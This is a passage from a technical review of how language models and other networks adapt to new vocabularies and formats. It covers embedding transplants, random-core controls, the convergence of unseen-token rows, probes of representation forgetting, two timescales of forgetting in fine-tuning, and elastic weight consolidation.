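*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a larger-scale case, in which engineers added tokens for languages that a model's tokenizer had split into too many pieces. They trained the new rows on 600 billion tokens with everything else frozen, including the old rows, which drifted harmfully when the layers above them could not adjust. This recovered most of the performance that the model lost when its tokenizer changed, but recovering the rest required training the whole model.

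### Borrowing another model's vocabulary

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, replaced a model's vocabulary without any training. They took the input rows of one language model, the donor, and put them into another, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The two models had learned separately, so their rows use different coordinates. As in model stitching, the researchers used least squares to fit a matrix that maps the donor's rows to Gemma's, using 80% of the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They then mapped the donor's rows for all the shared tokens through this matrix, rescaled them to the average length of Gemma's own rows and wrote them into Gemma's input table. They left the output table and the core unchanged.

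They tested the result on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Guessing gets 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag.

| Gemma's input rows for shared tokens | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 78.7% | 57.5% |
| From Qwen3-4B, mapped by least squares | 77.5% | 56.4% |
| From SmolLM2-1.7B, mapped by least squares | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| From Phi-2, mapped by least squares | 74.2% | 49.3% |
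| From Qwen3-4B, mapped by the best rotation | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| From Qwen3-4B, without a map | 49.4% | 25.4% |
| From Qwen3-4B, mapped by a random rotation | 49.8% | 25.8% |

Without the right map, the model falls to chance, so the core needs codes in its own coordinates. Those codes can be imprecise, though. For tokens left out of the fit, the cosine similarity between a mapped Qwen3 row and Gemma's own row averaged only 0.61. The best rotation matched tokens almost as well as least squares did. Under either map, the nearest Gemma row belonged to the same token for about 98% of the tokens left out of the fit. Yet the rotation left the model close to chance. A test that only checks whether new codes lie nearest to the right old codes can therefore suggest reuse even when the core cannot use the new codes.

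The transplant depends on a list of tokens that the two vocabularies share. The researchers had used between 62% and 72% of the tokens in the test questions to fit the map, so for most of the text the map only had to approximate rows it had been fitted to. The result shows that a core can work with a translated vocabulary when a translation exists, but the experiment did not test whether training on new text would find one.

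Another experiment by Kielian and colleagues connects a frozen speech recogniser's internal codes to a frozen language model through one trained linear layer, with normalisation before and after it. With Gemma-2-2B-IT, which had learned only from text, the system got 3.24% of words wrong on clear recordings. The codes that this kind of layer produced were unlike those of any word. Their median cosine similarity to the nearest token was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with about 0.55 to 0.63 between tokens and their own nearest neighbours. A frozen language model can therefore use a new input format even when its codes differ from the old ones. The layer did not work with a second language model when transferred through a map fitted on the two models' words. In 628,167 attempts with maps fitted without speech, no transcript had an error rate below 50%.

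### Moving layers and renaming words

When Parra copied the layers of an English-trained model into models trained on computer code, the resulting models matched the English model's brain-prediction score only if he also copied the English embeddings. He then transplanted parts one at a time and measured the score at different layers. Of the 360 combinations of part and layer, only two differed reliably from the unchanged model, one scoring higher and the other lower. Without a learned connection between the transplanted part and the rest of the model, this near-total lack of effect is as ambiguous as the failure of the larger transplants.

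A further control replaced each distinct content word in the English stories with its own invented word throughout. This kept the word frequencies, sentence structure and patterns of word co-occurrence. Models trained from scratch on the renamed stories predicted brain responses about as well as models trained on the originals, with scores of 0.115 and 0.107 respectively. The difference was not statistically significant with three models per version.

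This is roughly what the permutation argument predicts for an untrained network, which has no earlier links to lose. The result therefore does not test whether a model that already knows English would reuse its core for the renamed stories. The measure is also insensitive to grammar. Shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered the score by only 0.004, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of word order and still score almost the same.

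### What a random core can do

An experiment by Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, shows why embedding-only training needs a frozen random core as a control. They built transformers with two layers, gave the layers random weights and never trained them. Only the input embeddings (including those that mark each token's position) and the output embeddings could change. The networks learned four tasks:

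- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced

With a width of 1,024 units, the random networks got 100% on new examples of all four tasks. Fully trained networks of the same size got 100% on three tasks and 92.3% on the parentheses task. The parentheses task has a vocabulary of only four tokens, and training just the token rows of the two tables (2 × 4 × 1,024 = 8,192 numbers) was enough. Successful embedding-only training therefore doesn't prove that the core had learned anything useful beforehand, even when the trained part is tiny and the network generalises to new examples.

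The trained embeddings steer the activity of a wide random network into a small set of directions in which it already computes the right function. Zhong and Andreas call this *subspace selection*. In the modular addition task, the ten most important directions held 73% of the variation in the random network's embeddings, compared with 42% in the trained network's. A narrow network contains fewer functions that the embeddings can select, and random networks with 16 units scored only 1.3% on modular addition.

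Networks with random cores do much worse than fully trained ones when a task requires a lot of stored knowledge. On a list of arbitrary associations, a random network of width 128 memorised 4.5% and a fully trained one 80.5%. On simple English stories, the best random network reached a loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for full training. It gave the correct next token a probability of about 7% on average, against about 26% for the trained network (both geometric means). Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. It roughly matched a fully trained network of width 32, although it had about 10 million trainable weights and the smaller network had about 0.7 million.

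The objection is therefore strongest for algorithmic tasks in which all the embeddings can change. It is weaker for the multiplication symbol, since the digit embeddings were frozen and the model could already multiply. It does not apply to the vocabulary transplants, because nobody trained anything to fit the core.

### The comparison that isolates the core

Comparing a trained core with a random one is fair when both networks have the same shape, fresh embeddings, the same new text and the same number of updates. If the cores stay frozen, the difference in scores measures what the old core adds. If all the weights can change, the difference measures how much the old core speeds up learning.

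*Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026) compared Icelandic models that started from different weights, all of which could change during training. The models used a vocabulary of 32,768 Icelandic tokens and learned to fill in hidden words in Icelandic text. One group started with random weights. Another started with random embeddings but kept the transformer layers of Ettin, a family of models trained on English and computer code. A third kept Ettin's layers and started with translated embeddings, which Einarsson made by splitting each Icelandic token into the pieces that Ettin's own tokenizer would use and averaging the embeddings of those pieces.

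The layers alone accounted for 62% to 90% of the reduction in loss that the layers and translated embeddings achieved together. This benefit came from the layers, since the fresh embeddings contained no information from English. The table gives the layers' share for two Icelandic tasks after a small amount of training (10 tokens for each of the model's weights).

| Model size | Question answering | Judging grammatical sentences |
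|---|---|---|
| 12 million weights | 50% | 8% |
| 25 million weights | 74% | 77% |
| 59 million weights | 93% | all |

Each share is a ratio of two noisy differences and depends on a single pretraining run with the layers alone, so the exact values are uncertain. Einarsson concludes that the layers account for more of the transfer as models grow.

With Ettin's layers and the translated embeddings, a model with one billion weights needed 10 billion Icelandic tokens to do about as well on four tasks as a model trained from scratch on 80 billion. Across all model sizes and amounts of text, Einarsson compared models that started from an English or multilingual model with models trained from scratch on the same text. The pretrained models did significantly better in 104 of 170 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Their advantage shrank as the amount of Icelandic text grew, which suggests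 that the reused layers mainly provide what a model could also learn from enough Icelandic text.

An accident in the data provides evidence that specific knowledge can carry over to a new vocabulary. Ettin's training data included 30,000 English questions, with answers, from WinoGrande, a test in which the model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to and guessing scores 50%. On the Icelandic translation, the billion-weight model that started from Ettin scored 78.7%, and the one trained from scratch scored 59.2%. At 378 million weights the scores were 67.9% and 48.9%, and at 136 million both were near chance. Part of the gap probably comes from the larger Ettin-based models using their knowledge of the English test in Icelandic. These models had the translated embeddings, however, so the gap can't be attributed to the layers alone.

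The Icelandic comparison doesn't show which property of the English layers helped, because no control network was first trained on something unrelated. A fourth group with layers trained on text without sentence structure would separate the general benefits of training from the benefits of what English and Icelandic have in common.

### Why models fail on symbols they have never seen

New rows can start with poor values. Many models have spare vocabulary tokens for later use, which never occur in the training text. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that the rows for these tokens become almost identical during training, which makes them hard to tell apart later.

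Researchers trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems with letters or other symbols as variables. A typical problem gives the rule "if A then B" and the fact A, and asks whether B is true. The model writes out its reasoning step by step. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of training and then used them as variables. Models that solved the problems with familiar symbols failed when even one symbol was unfamiliar. The models had learned never to write an unseen token, so they skipped it in their reasoning or replaced it with a familiar symbol.

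The output gradient explains this habit. A token that never appears always has y_k = 0, so every update pushes its row away from the current code h. All the unseen tokens receive nearly the same push. Weight decay removes what remains of their original differences. For plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance between two unseen rows changes at each update by a factor of at most

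1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the decay, r the greatest possible length of h and p the highest probability that the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned that these tokens don't occur, p is tiny, the factor falls below 1 and the rows converge.

In their experiments, the decay was too weak to cause this by itself. The step size was at most 0.0001 and the decay 0.001, so each update shrank a difference by at most one part in ten million. The rows also became similar without any decay. The AdamW optimiser probably matters here because it rescales small gradients into steps of normal size, so even a weak push in a common direction can come to dominate every unseen row.

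If the model uses one table for inputs and outputs, the convergence affects reading as well as writing. Two unseen variables then have nearly the same input code, and the core cannot keep track of which is which. The researchers tested several remedies:

- Extra attention heads that copy a token's input embedding directly to the output let the model write a single unfamiliar symbol, if it had trained with 9,600 different symbols. They did not help when all the variables were unfamiliar.
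- Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values allowed every model to handle unseen symbols, because random rows stay distinct.
- Giving the embeddings new random values every 100 updates also worked when the model had the copying heads, trained with many different symbols, or both.

Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 unused tokens, show the same effect. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the largest, it was 0.24 compared with 0.01. When trained on logic problems, the smallest model reached 90% accuracy in under 500 updates if the variables were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 if they were unused tokens.

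After a switch to a new vocabulary, the old words' tokens no longer appear, so their rows could converge in the same way unless the experimenter freezes them. There is a hint of this in Gemma 3. Some HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts became more alike during instruction tuning, when they were probably rare in the training data.

*Names Don't Matter* (2026) suggests that the difficulty can lie entirely in the symbols' codes. The researchers took a transformer that had learned logic problems with five variable names and could not handle larger sets. They converted it to a design in which names are interchangeable, without adding weights, and trained it briefly. In one of the two logics tested, the converted model was about as accurate as one trained from scratch in the new design, and after one pass through the data it did better on problems unlike the training ones. This is consistent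 with the original model having a core that could still reason but could not apply its reasoning to new names.

### Preparing a model for new vocabularies

Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, used embedding resets during pretraining to make a core easier to reuse. They built on an earlier procedure for moving an English model to a new language:

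1. Pretrain the model on English.
2. Freeze the core and train new embeddings on unlabelled text in the new language.
3. Separately, freeze the English embeddings and train the core on an English task.
4. Combine the new embeddings with the core from step 3, and test the task in the new language.

One experiment measured how much text step 2, relearning the embeddings, needs by using English as the new language, so that the original embeddings were a known perfect solution. With plenty of text, the relearned embeddings gave close to 80% accuracy on the inference task. Accuracy dropped sharply below 10 million tokens and fell to about 35%, which is chance, with the smallest amounts. Even a core that fits the language perfectly is therefore of little use until the model has seen enough text to relearn its embeddings.

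They then pretrained a RoBERTa model on English for 125,000 updates, replacing its embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 updates without resetting the rest of the network. The loss jumped after each reset and fell again as the model relearned the vocabulary. They adapted this model and one pretrained without resets to other languages, using only 5 million tokens per language.

| Language | Accuracy with ordinary pretraining | Accuracy with resets |
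|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| Spanish | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 59.5% |
| Thai | 35.3% | 59.7% |
| Average of 14 languages | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| English, without adaptation | 86.1% | 85.1% |

The gains were largest in languages distant from English, while in English the model with resets scored one percentage point lower than the ordinary model. The model with resets also learned faster. After 5,000 updates, or 4% of the full adaptation, it averaged 57.8%, while the ordinary model averaged 37.2%, barely above chance.

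Both models had the same architecture and learned from the same English text, so the difference must come from the resets' effect on the core. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary core relies on shortcuts tied to particular embedding values, and that a core learns something more general when those values are repeatedly reset, but they did not test this directly.

Lazić and colleagues explain the benefit of resets differently, by the convergence of unseen embedding rows. Their results with frozen embeddings support this explanation for logic problems, because the core always received the same fixed rows and could easily have relied on shortcuts, yet it still handled new symbols. But convergence cannot explain the results across languages, because both models started the new language with fresh random embeddings and the ordinary core still learned to use them more slowly.

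## Is the old format erased or only out of reach?

Most experiments with new vocabularies measure how well a model learns the new words. It is harder to establish what happens to the old ones, because a model can fail a test either when the old representations are gone or when the readout no longer fits them. For example, if the two hidden units in the earlier network trade places and the readout stays the same, the network loses the behaviour but keeps the representation.

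### What a linear probe measures

Davari, Asadi and colleagues used linear probes to separate these two kinds of loss in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022). After training a network on several tasks, they fitted a new linear classifier, the probe, to its last hidden layer using an old task's training images. They call the drop in the probe's test accuracy during later training *representation forgetting*. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples of the old task, so its accuracy measures what someone with the old data could recover, not what the network can do on its own.

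In one experiment, a convolutional network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten, with separate outputs for each group. The table shows its accuracy on the first group, where random guessing would get 10%.

| Training | When first learned | Own outputs after ten groups | New probe after ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Plain, network four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
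| Rehearsal with 20 old images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Rehearsal saved 40 points of accuracy when measured by the network's own outputs, but only 11 when measured by a new probe. Widening the network barely changed output accuracy but raised probe accuracy by almost six points. This may explain why Ramasesh and colleagues, who measured output accuracy, saw almost no effect of width.

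Davari and colleagues also repeated Ramasesh and colleagues' experiment with two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Output accuracy on the first group fell from 85% to 64%, while probe accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The similarity (CKA) between the old and new representations in the last block was just 0.22, so representations can change a great deal and still separate the classes.

### Remembered, or learned again from other tasks?

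Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe can do well on a task that the network has never seen, because other tasks have taught it useful features. They therefore divide the loss by what the network gained from the task in the first place:

relative forgetting = (score right after the task − score later) ÷ (score right after the task − score just before it)

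Here is an example with invented numbers for a task with five classes.

| Measure | Before the task | Right after | Later | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outputs | 20% | 85% | 23% | 62 | 95% |
| New probe | 70% | 86% | 71% | 15 | 94% |

Hess and colleagues studied a network that learned 19 groups of five classes from a set of photographs. The probe's accuracy fell by far fewer points than that of the network's outputs, but it had also gained far fewer points from learning each task. As a share of that gain, the representations lost about as much as the outputs did, except on the first few tasks.

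To explain the exception, they trained a second network on the same sequence but left out one task. Right after that task, a probe scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher on the network that had learned it than on the one that had not. By the end of the sequence, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.3 points for each of the nine tasks they tested. Most of what the network kept from an early task seemed to be what the later tasks also taught.

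The loss also limited how much the network improved on a task outside the sequence. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one probe to the representations from all the copies together. After the first task, the combined copies improved by 27.4 points on the outside task, while the ordinary network improved by 9.3.

Davari and colleagues' figures are a fair guide to how much a new classifier could recover, but they are weak evidence of memory because they include no comparison with a network that was never trained on the old task. For a format change, the equivalent control is a network trained only on the new format.

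*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) discusses a similar warning about probes from van de Ven and colleagues. It adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance recovers, which it describes as stronger than a probe alone. But a reset classifier also learns from old examples, so this test needs the same control.

Researchers find a similar gap when they try to make a network forget on purpose. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares seven methods for removing one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Several of them cut output accuracy on that class to zero, but a probe could still easily recognise the class from the hidden representations.

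### A grammar with half its rules removed

Probes at the end of training don't show the timing of forgetting. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each sequence has 16 tokens, which form the bottom row of a tree with four levels above them. Every point in the tree holds one of 24 symbols, and a table of rules gives each symbol six interchangeable ways to expand into a pair of symbols on the level below, like different words with the same meaning. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the whole tree.

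Luo and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token, then *fine-tuned* them, which means continuing the training on narrower data. The new sequences used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. Nothing penalised the other three, which simply no longer appeared. During fine-tuning, the researchers measured three things:

- how often the model's own sequences used the deleted rules
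- how similar the model's codes were for two versions of a sequence, one with a kept expansion and one with a deleted expansion of the same symbol
- how well the model predicted a final token that followed the kept rules, when the rest of the sequence used deleted ones

The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated soon fell from about half to almost zero. The codes for kept and deleted expansions stayed nearly identical until the model had trained for orders of magnitude longer. Then they drifted apart, and predictions from contexts with deleted rules became worse at the same time. In between, the model could still interpret rules that it no longer produced.

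Prompting did not bring back the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues prompted a fine-tuned model with the first half of a sequence, and about half of the rules used in that prompt were deleted ones. The model usually wrote a second half that fit the first but used only kept rules.

### Why the codes outlast the behaviour

The explanation depends on the Adam optimiser, which trained these models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by

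−η m ÷ (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient keeps the same value g, then m = g and √v = |g|, so each step has a size of about η however small g is.

With learning rate η, a weight moves about ηt in t updates if every step points the same way. If the directions are random, most steps cancel and it typically moves only η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η updates in the steady case and (d/η)² in the random case. Luo and colleagues proposed that a steady gradient suppresses the deleted rules in the output, while random noise from batch to batch gradually wears away the codes. If so, a learning rate ten times lower should make the suppression ten times slower and the loss of the codes a hundred times slower.

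The results at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, fit this prediction. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against ηt, and the curves for the codes coincided when plotted against η²t.

They then changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down any token that was already very unlikely. The suppression levelled off, but the codes decayed exactly as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the decay or, if the pull was strong enough, prevented it. Weight decay could make the codes disappear sooner. Neither changed how fast the deleted rules disappeared from the output.

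With three expansions left per symbol, the rules on each level of the tree took about √3 (1.7) times as long to suppress as those on the level below. In a simplified linear theory, this is because a token gives weaker information about symbols further up the tree. The theory correctly predicts when suppression starts only for the lowest level, and Luo and colleagues leave the other levels as an open problem.

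They also measured how many updates a fine-tuned model needed to relearn the deleted rules. Models taken between the two changes relearned the rules on the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. After the codes had decayed, only the top level kept this advantage. But relearning slowed even while the codes were intact, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable. The bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a representation is gone, though this test used a single run.

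### When new rules replace the old ones

Deleting rules only narrows the data, but a format change also introduces something new. Luo and colleagues came closer to a format change in a further experiment, where they drew a new rule table for one level and kept the others. A new bottom table changes how tokens spell out the symbols above them but leaves the higher rules the same.

After the model first adjusted to this change, its loss settled near the level of random guessing. It then fell in steps, one level of the tree after another, much as it had during the first training. Recovery took longer the lower the new table was. If the model had connected the new token pairs to its old symbols, the loss should have dropped all at once after it learned the pairs. The steps suggest that it rebuilt much of the hierarchy, although Luo and colleagues caution that their measurements do not establish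 that the old codes were completely lost.

### Two languages, then one

Luo and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment with real languages. They trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French at random from sentence to sentence. Then they fine-tuned it on English only.

The model stopped generating French well before 100 updates. One test of whether it still understood French compared its representation of a French sentence with its representation of the same words in scrambled order. A model that no longer understands French should represent the two similarly, and their similarity rose sharply only after about 100 updates. The model's ability to predict English sentences from a French context also declined later than its ability to predict French.

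They then resumed training on both languages. A model that had spent 100 updates on English alone recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 or more updates on English alone, a model needed nearly as much training to recover French as a model that had never seen French needed to learn it. Hess and colleagues asked for this kind of control, and it is stronger evidence that the model lost its French than a low probe score would be. The English-only model still learned French faster than an untrained network did.

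French was easy to recover for only a short time, since 100 updates cover about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining text. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish, whose grammars are much less alike, but each language had only one fine-tuning run. In two larger code models fine-tuned to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

Noise may not fully explain the loss of French. The bilingual model used one table for both input embeddings and output weights, so lowering the probability of French words in its output also changed the embeddings it used to read them. The tests with different learning rates covered only the artificial grammar.

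In *Spurious forgetting in continual learning of language models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for forgetting that does not reflect a real loss of knowledge. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models are between the two timescales, when fine-tuning has already changed the behaviour but the representations are largely intact. On this account, the forgetting would become real if fine-tuning went on long enough.

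### English words that Korean text never uses

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced part of a language model's forgetting to a specific set of weights. They trained several models further on 40 million tokens of Korean, without any of the original data, and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code. Then they repeated the training, freezing one group of weights at a time. The groups differed in location and in the size of √v, Adam's running measure of the gradient.

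The table gives the share of forgetting that disappeared when the weights with the smallest gradients in each place were frozen. The same number of weights was frozen in every column.

| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
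| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion (one table for inputs and outputs) | 51.0% | – | 12.3% |

The models learned Korean at least as well with their output embeddings frozen. In a sixth model, with 160 million weights, training collapsed at the chosen learning rate and freezing did not help, but the usual pattern returned at a lower learning rate.

The mechanism is the same one that makes the output rows of unseen tokens converge, described in the previous section. At each update, the output row of a token absent from the Korean text gets a tiny gradient in a consistent direction, and Adam turns consistent gradients into nearly full-size steps. The token's input row gets no gradient, so freezing the input embeddings made no difference.

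This also suggests raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, as a remedy. Adam normally moves a typical weight there, with √v of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, by 83% of a full step, since 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.83. The larger ε would reduce this to 0.05%. Elsewhere in the model, a typical weight has √v of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so raising ε there too would cut its step to 17% of a full step, which could slow the learning of Korean.

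Han and colleagues tested the remedy on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven models whose training was stable, and it generally did not reduce how much they learned. The exception was the 410-million-weight Pythia, which learned 7% less Korean on average over six runs because two of the runs went badly. The researchers also tested three of the models with code or mathematics as the new text, and the remedy removed 25% to 73% of the forgetting.

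The network forgot more when the new text left out or rarely used more of the old vocabulary, but forgetting did not rise in proportion. Han and colleagues measured the share of correct next tokens in the old kinds of text that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the 410-million-weight Pythia, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. The loss on the old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively.

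The remedy leaves a third or more of the forgetting in place, and it depends on an optimiser that rescales gradients as Adam does. When the new text was English instructions, which use familiar words, most of the forgetting came from other layers, where the same weights also store what the model is learning. Freezing the lowest layers, a remedy that Han and colleagues associate with Zheng and colleagues' work, made the Qwen model forget more English and learn less Korean.

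Editing the table of output weights after training did not repair the damage either. Subtracting the movement shared by the rows of absent tokens recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Han and colleagues found that this shared movement mostly helped the model predict Korean, while each row's remaining movement partly made up for the damage to English. Removing that remaining movement made the forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. None of these edits refitted the rows to English text, so they don't show whether the codes that English needs were still there.

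### Gone, turned or unread

A probe for whole classes can miss the loss of smaller features. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) looked for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that express a hidden representation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Some patterns responded to penguins, others to brown furry objects.

One study fitted an autoencoder to a network's codes for an old task, then fed it the codes that the same images produced after later training. Many of the autoencoder's patterns were no longer active. When the study fitted a linear map from the new codes back to the old ones, many of these patterns returned. For each pattern that stayed inactive, the study tested whether a classifier could still predict it from the new codes.

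No pattern was completely lost, but the threshold was low. Any classifier score above 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as survival, and one example of a surviving pattern scored 0.28. When the network learned ten tasks in a row, the map recovered less and less for most training methods.

Accuracy did not reliably indicate which patterns survived. The table gives accuracy on the first five classes of CIFAR-10. One of the methods, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes to the old outputs while the network trains on new images.

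| Method | When first learned | After five more classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| Rehearsal with extra penalties (DER++) | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.4% | 90.8% |

EWC had the lowest accuracy, but the inactive patterns were easier to predict from its codes than from the rehearsal method's. Filus and colleagues did not run the control with a network that never learned the old task, so general visual features could account for some of the recovery.

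*Putting a Face to Forgetting* explains geometrically why some features are recoverable and others aren't. It treats each feature as a direction φ in a layer's activity, whose length is the strength of the feature. During later training, a feature can turn or fade. The *capacity* of feature i measures how much of its direction it has to itself:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² ÷ Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

Suppose a layer has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a capacity of 1. If both turn by the same angle, their capacities stay at 1, and a new readout recovers them fully. If only the first one turns, to (0.6, 0.8), its capacity falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.64) = 0.61. If it also shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.28. Shrinking alone does not reduce capacity, because a feature of (0.1, 0) that overlaps with nothing still has a capacity of 1, and a new readout could multiply it by ten. When a layer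 holds more features than units, some overlap is unavoidable, and no linear readout can remove all the resulting noise.

The paper tests this on an image transformer that learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes in five pairs. After training, the paper rebuilds each task's readout from the current directions of the features that had mattered for that task. This restores accuracy on the first task but hardly improves the others, and the paper concludes that the features' fading was the main cause of the loss. The result looks worse than Filus and colleagues' partly because the test is stricter. It rebuilds the readout from a formula, whereas Filus and colleagues fitted their map to old images, and a fitted map can amplify a faint feature.

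Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, 2026) used artificial data to track known features through a series of tasks with rehearsal. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others lost the most strength. Strong features held up even when they overlapped with many others.

### When a new readout is enough

Fitting a new readout works if the hidden codes still separate the old answers, and it may need very little data. In one of Davari and colleagues' tests, a network trained with a loss that groups images of the same class classified old images by comparing them with the average code of five examples per class. It got 48% on the first of ten groups, against 21% for ordinary training, although part of this gain may come from the different loss. Luo and colleagues showed with a bilingual model that a language model is most likely to be easy to repair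 soon after the switch.

A new readout can fail completely after a format change, even if every concept is intact. In the earlier example with two stroke detectors, the rewritten first layer gives the code (0, 0) for both old images. No readout can tell two identical codes apart, however many old examples it trains on. The fault is in the encoder, and retraining the first layer on the old format, with the core and readout frozen, fixes it. A new readout therefore cannot help a network that has no spare units and reuses its concepts perfectly for the new format.

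Larger networks would hide this failure. Their first layers still respond in varied ways to old images, so a new readout could score highly on shuffled digits by relearning the task from these responses, without using the old stroke detectors. Besides running the control that learned only the new format, an experimenter could check whether retraining just the encoder restores the old accuracy with fewer examples.

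## Can a network stay stable and still learn after many format changes?

A network trained on many formats in a row can forget earlier ones, and it can also become worse at learning new ones. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

### Springs on the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from Bayes' rule. If a network learns task A and then task B, the probability of a set of weights w given both sets of data satisfies

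log p(w|A, B) = log p(B|w) + log p(w|A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, and the last term does not depend on the weights. Everything worth remembering about task A is therefore in p(w|A), the probability of each setting of the weights after task A. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell-shaped curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value after task A, w*. The curve is narrow if the weight has high Fisher information F, the importance score described earlier. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, so the network minimises

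L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The method relies on large networks having many solutions to task B, so that one of them probably lies near the solution to A.

The two-weight model from the first section shows why the stiffness has to vary between weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and in task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. After task A the weights are (1, 0), and only w₁ affects the answer to A, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. A uniform penalty gives both weights the same stiffness.

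| Training on task B | Final weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty, λ = 1 | (0.67, −0.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Uniform penalty, λ = 8 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| EWC, any λ above 0 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three pixel orders of MNIST in turn. With plain SGD, the network forgot the first order, and the damage grew with each new one. A uniform penalty on weight changes reduced the forgetting, but the network could not learn the new orders properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), it learned the new orders and forgot little of the earlier ones.

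They also compared EWC with dropout on longer sequences. They tried 50 random settings and stopped training when the error on all the pixel orders seen so far began to rise, which gave dropout the benefit of old data. Dropout still did not scale to more formats, while EWC's error grew only modestly.

EWC makes weights harder to change with each new format, because it adds penalties for moving them and never removes any. Suppose that a weight has an importance of 1 for every earlier format, that λ is 1, and that all the penalties pull towards the same value. If a new format has the loss ½(w − target)², the weight moves only 1/(t + 1) of the way to its new target after t earlier formats. That is half the way after one format, 9% after ten and about 0.1% after 800. Weights that matter to few formats stay flexible, so a larger network can postpone the problem. This fits published results on ten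 pixel orders, where EWC scores much higher in wider networks.

### Gates and penalties in a model with exact answers

Hiratani compared several remedies in his linear model, where a is the similarity between two tasks' inputs and b the similarity between their answers. One remedy is *activity gating*, in which the network uses a random fraction g of its inputs for each task and ignores the rest. Of the inputs that are on during the second task, only a fraction g were also on during the first. The effective overlap falls from a to ga, and the formulas become

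transfer = ga(2b − ga)

retention = 1 − g²a²(g²a² − 2gab + 1)

Hiratani also solved the model for a uniform penalty on weight changes, with a strength set by a number γ that runs from 1 (no penalty) to 0 (an infinitely strong penalty). Transfer is the same as for gating with g = γ, but retention includes an extra loss of (1 − γ)², because the penalty also stops the network from fully learning the first task. The table gives transfer and then retention for each case.

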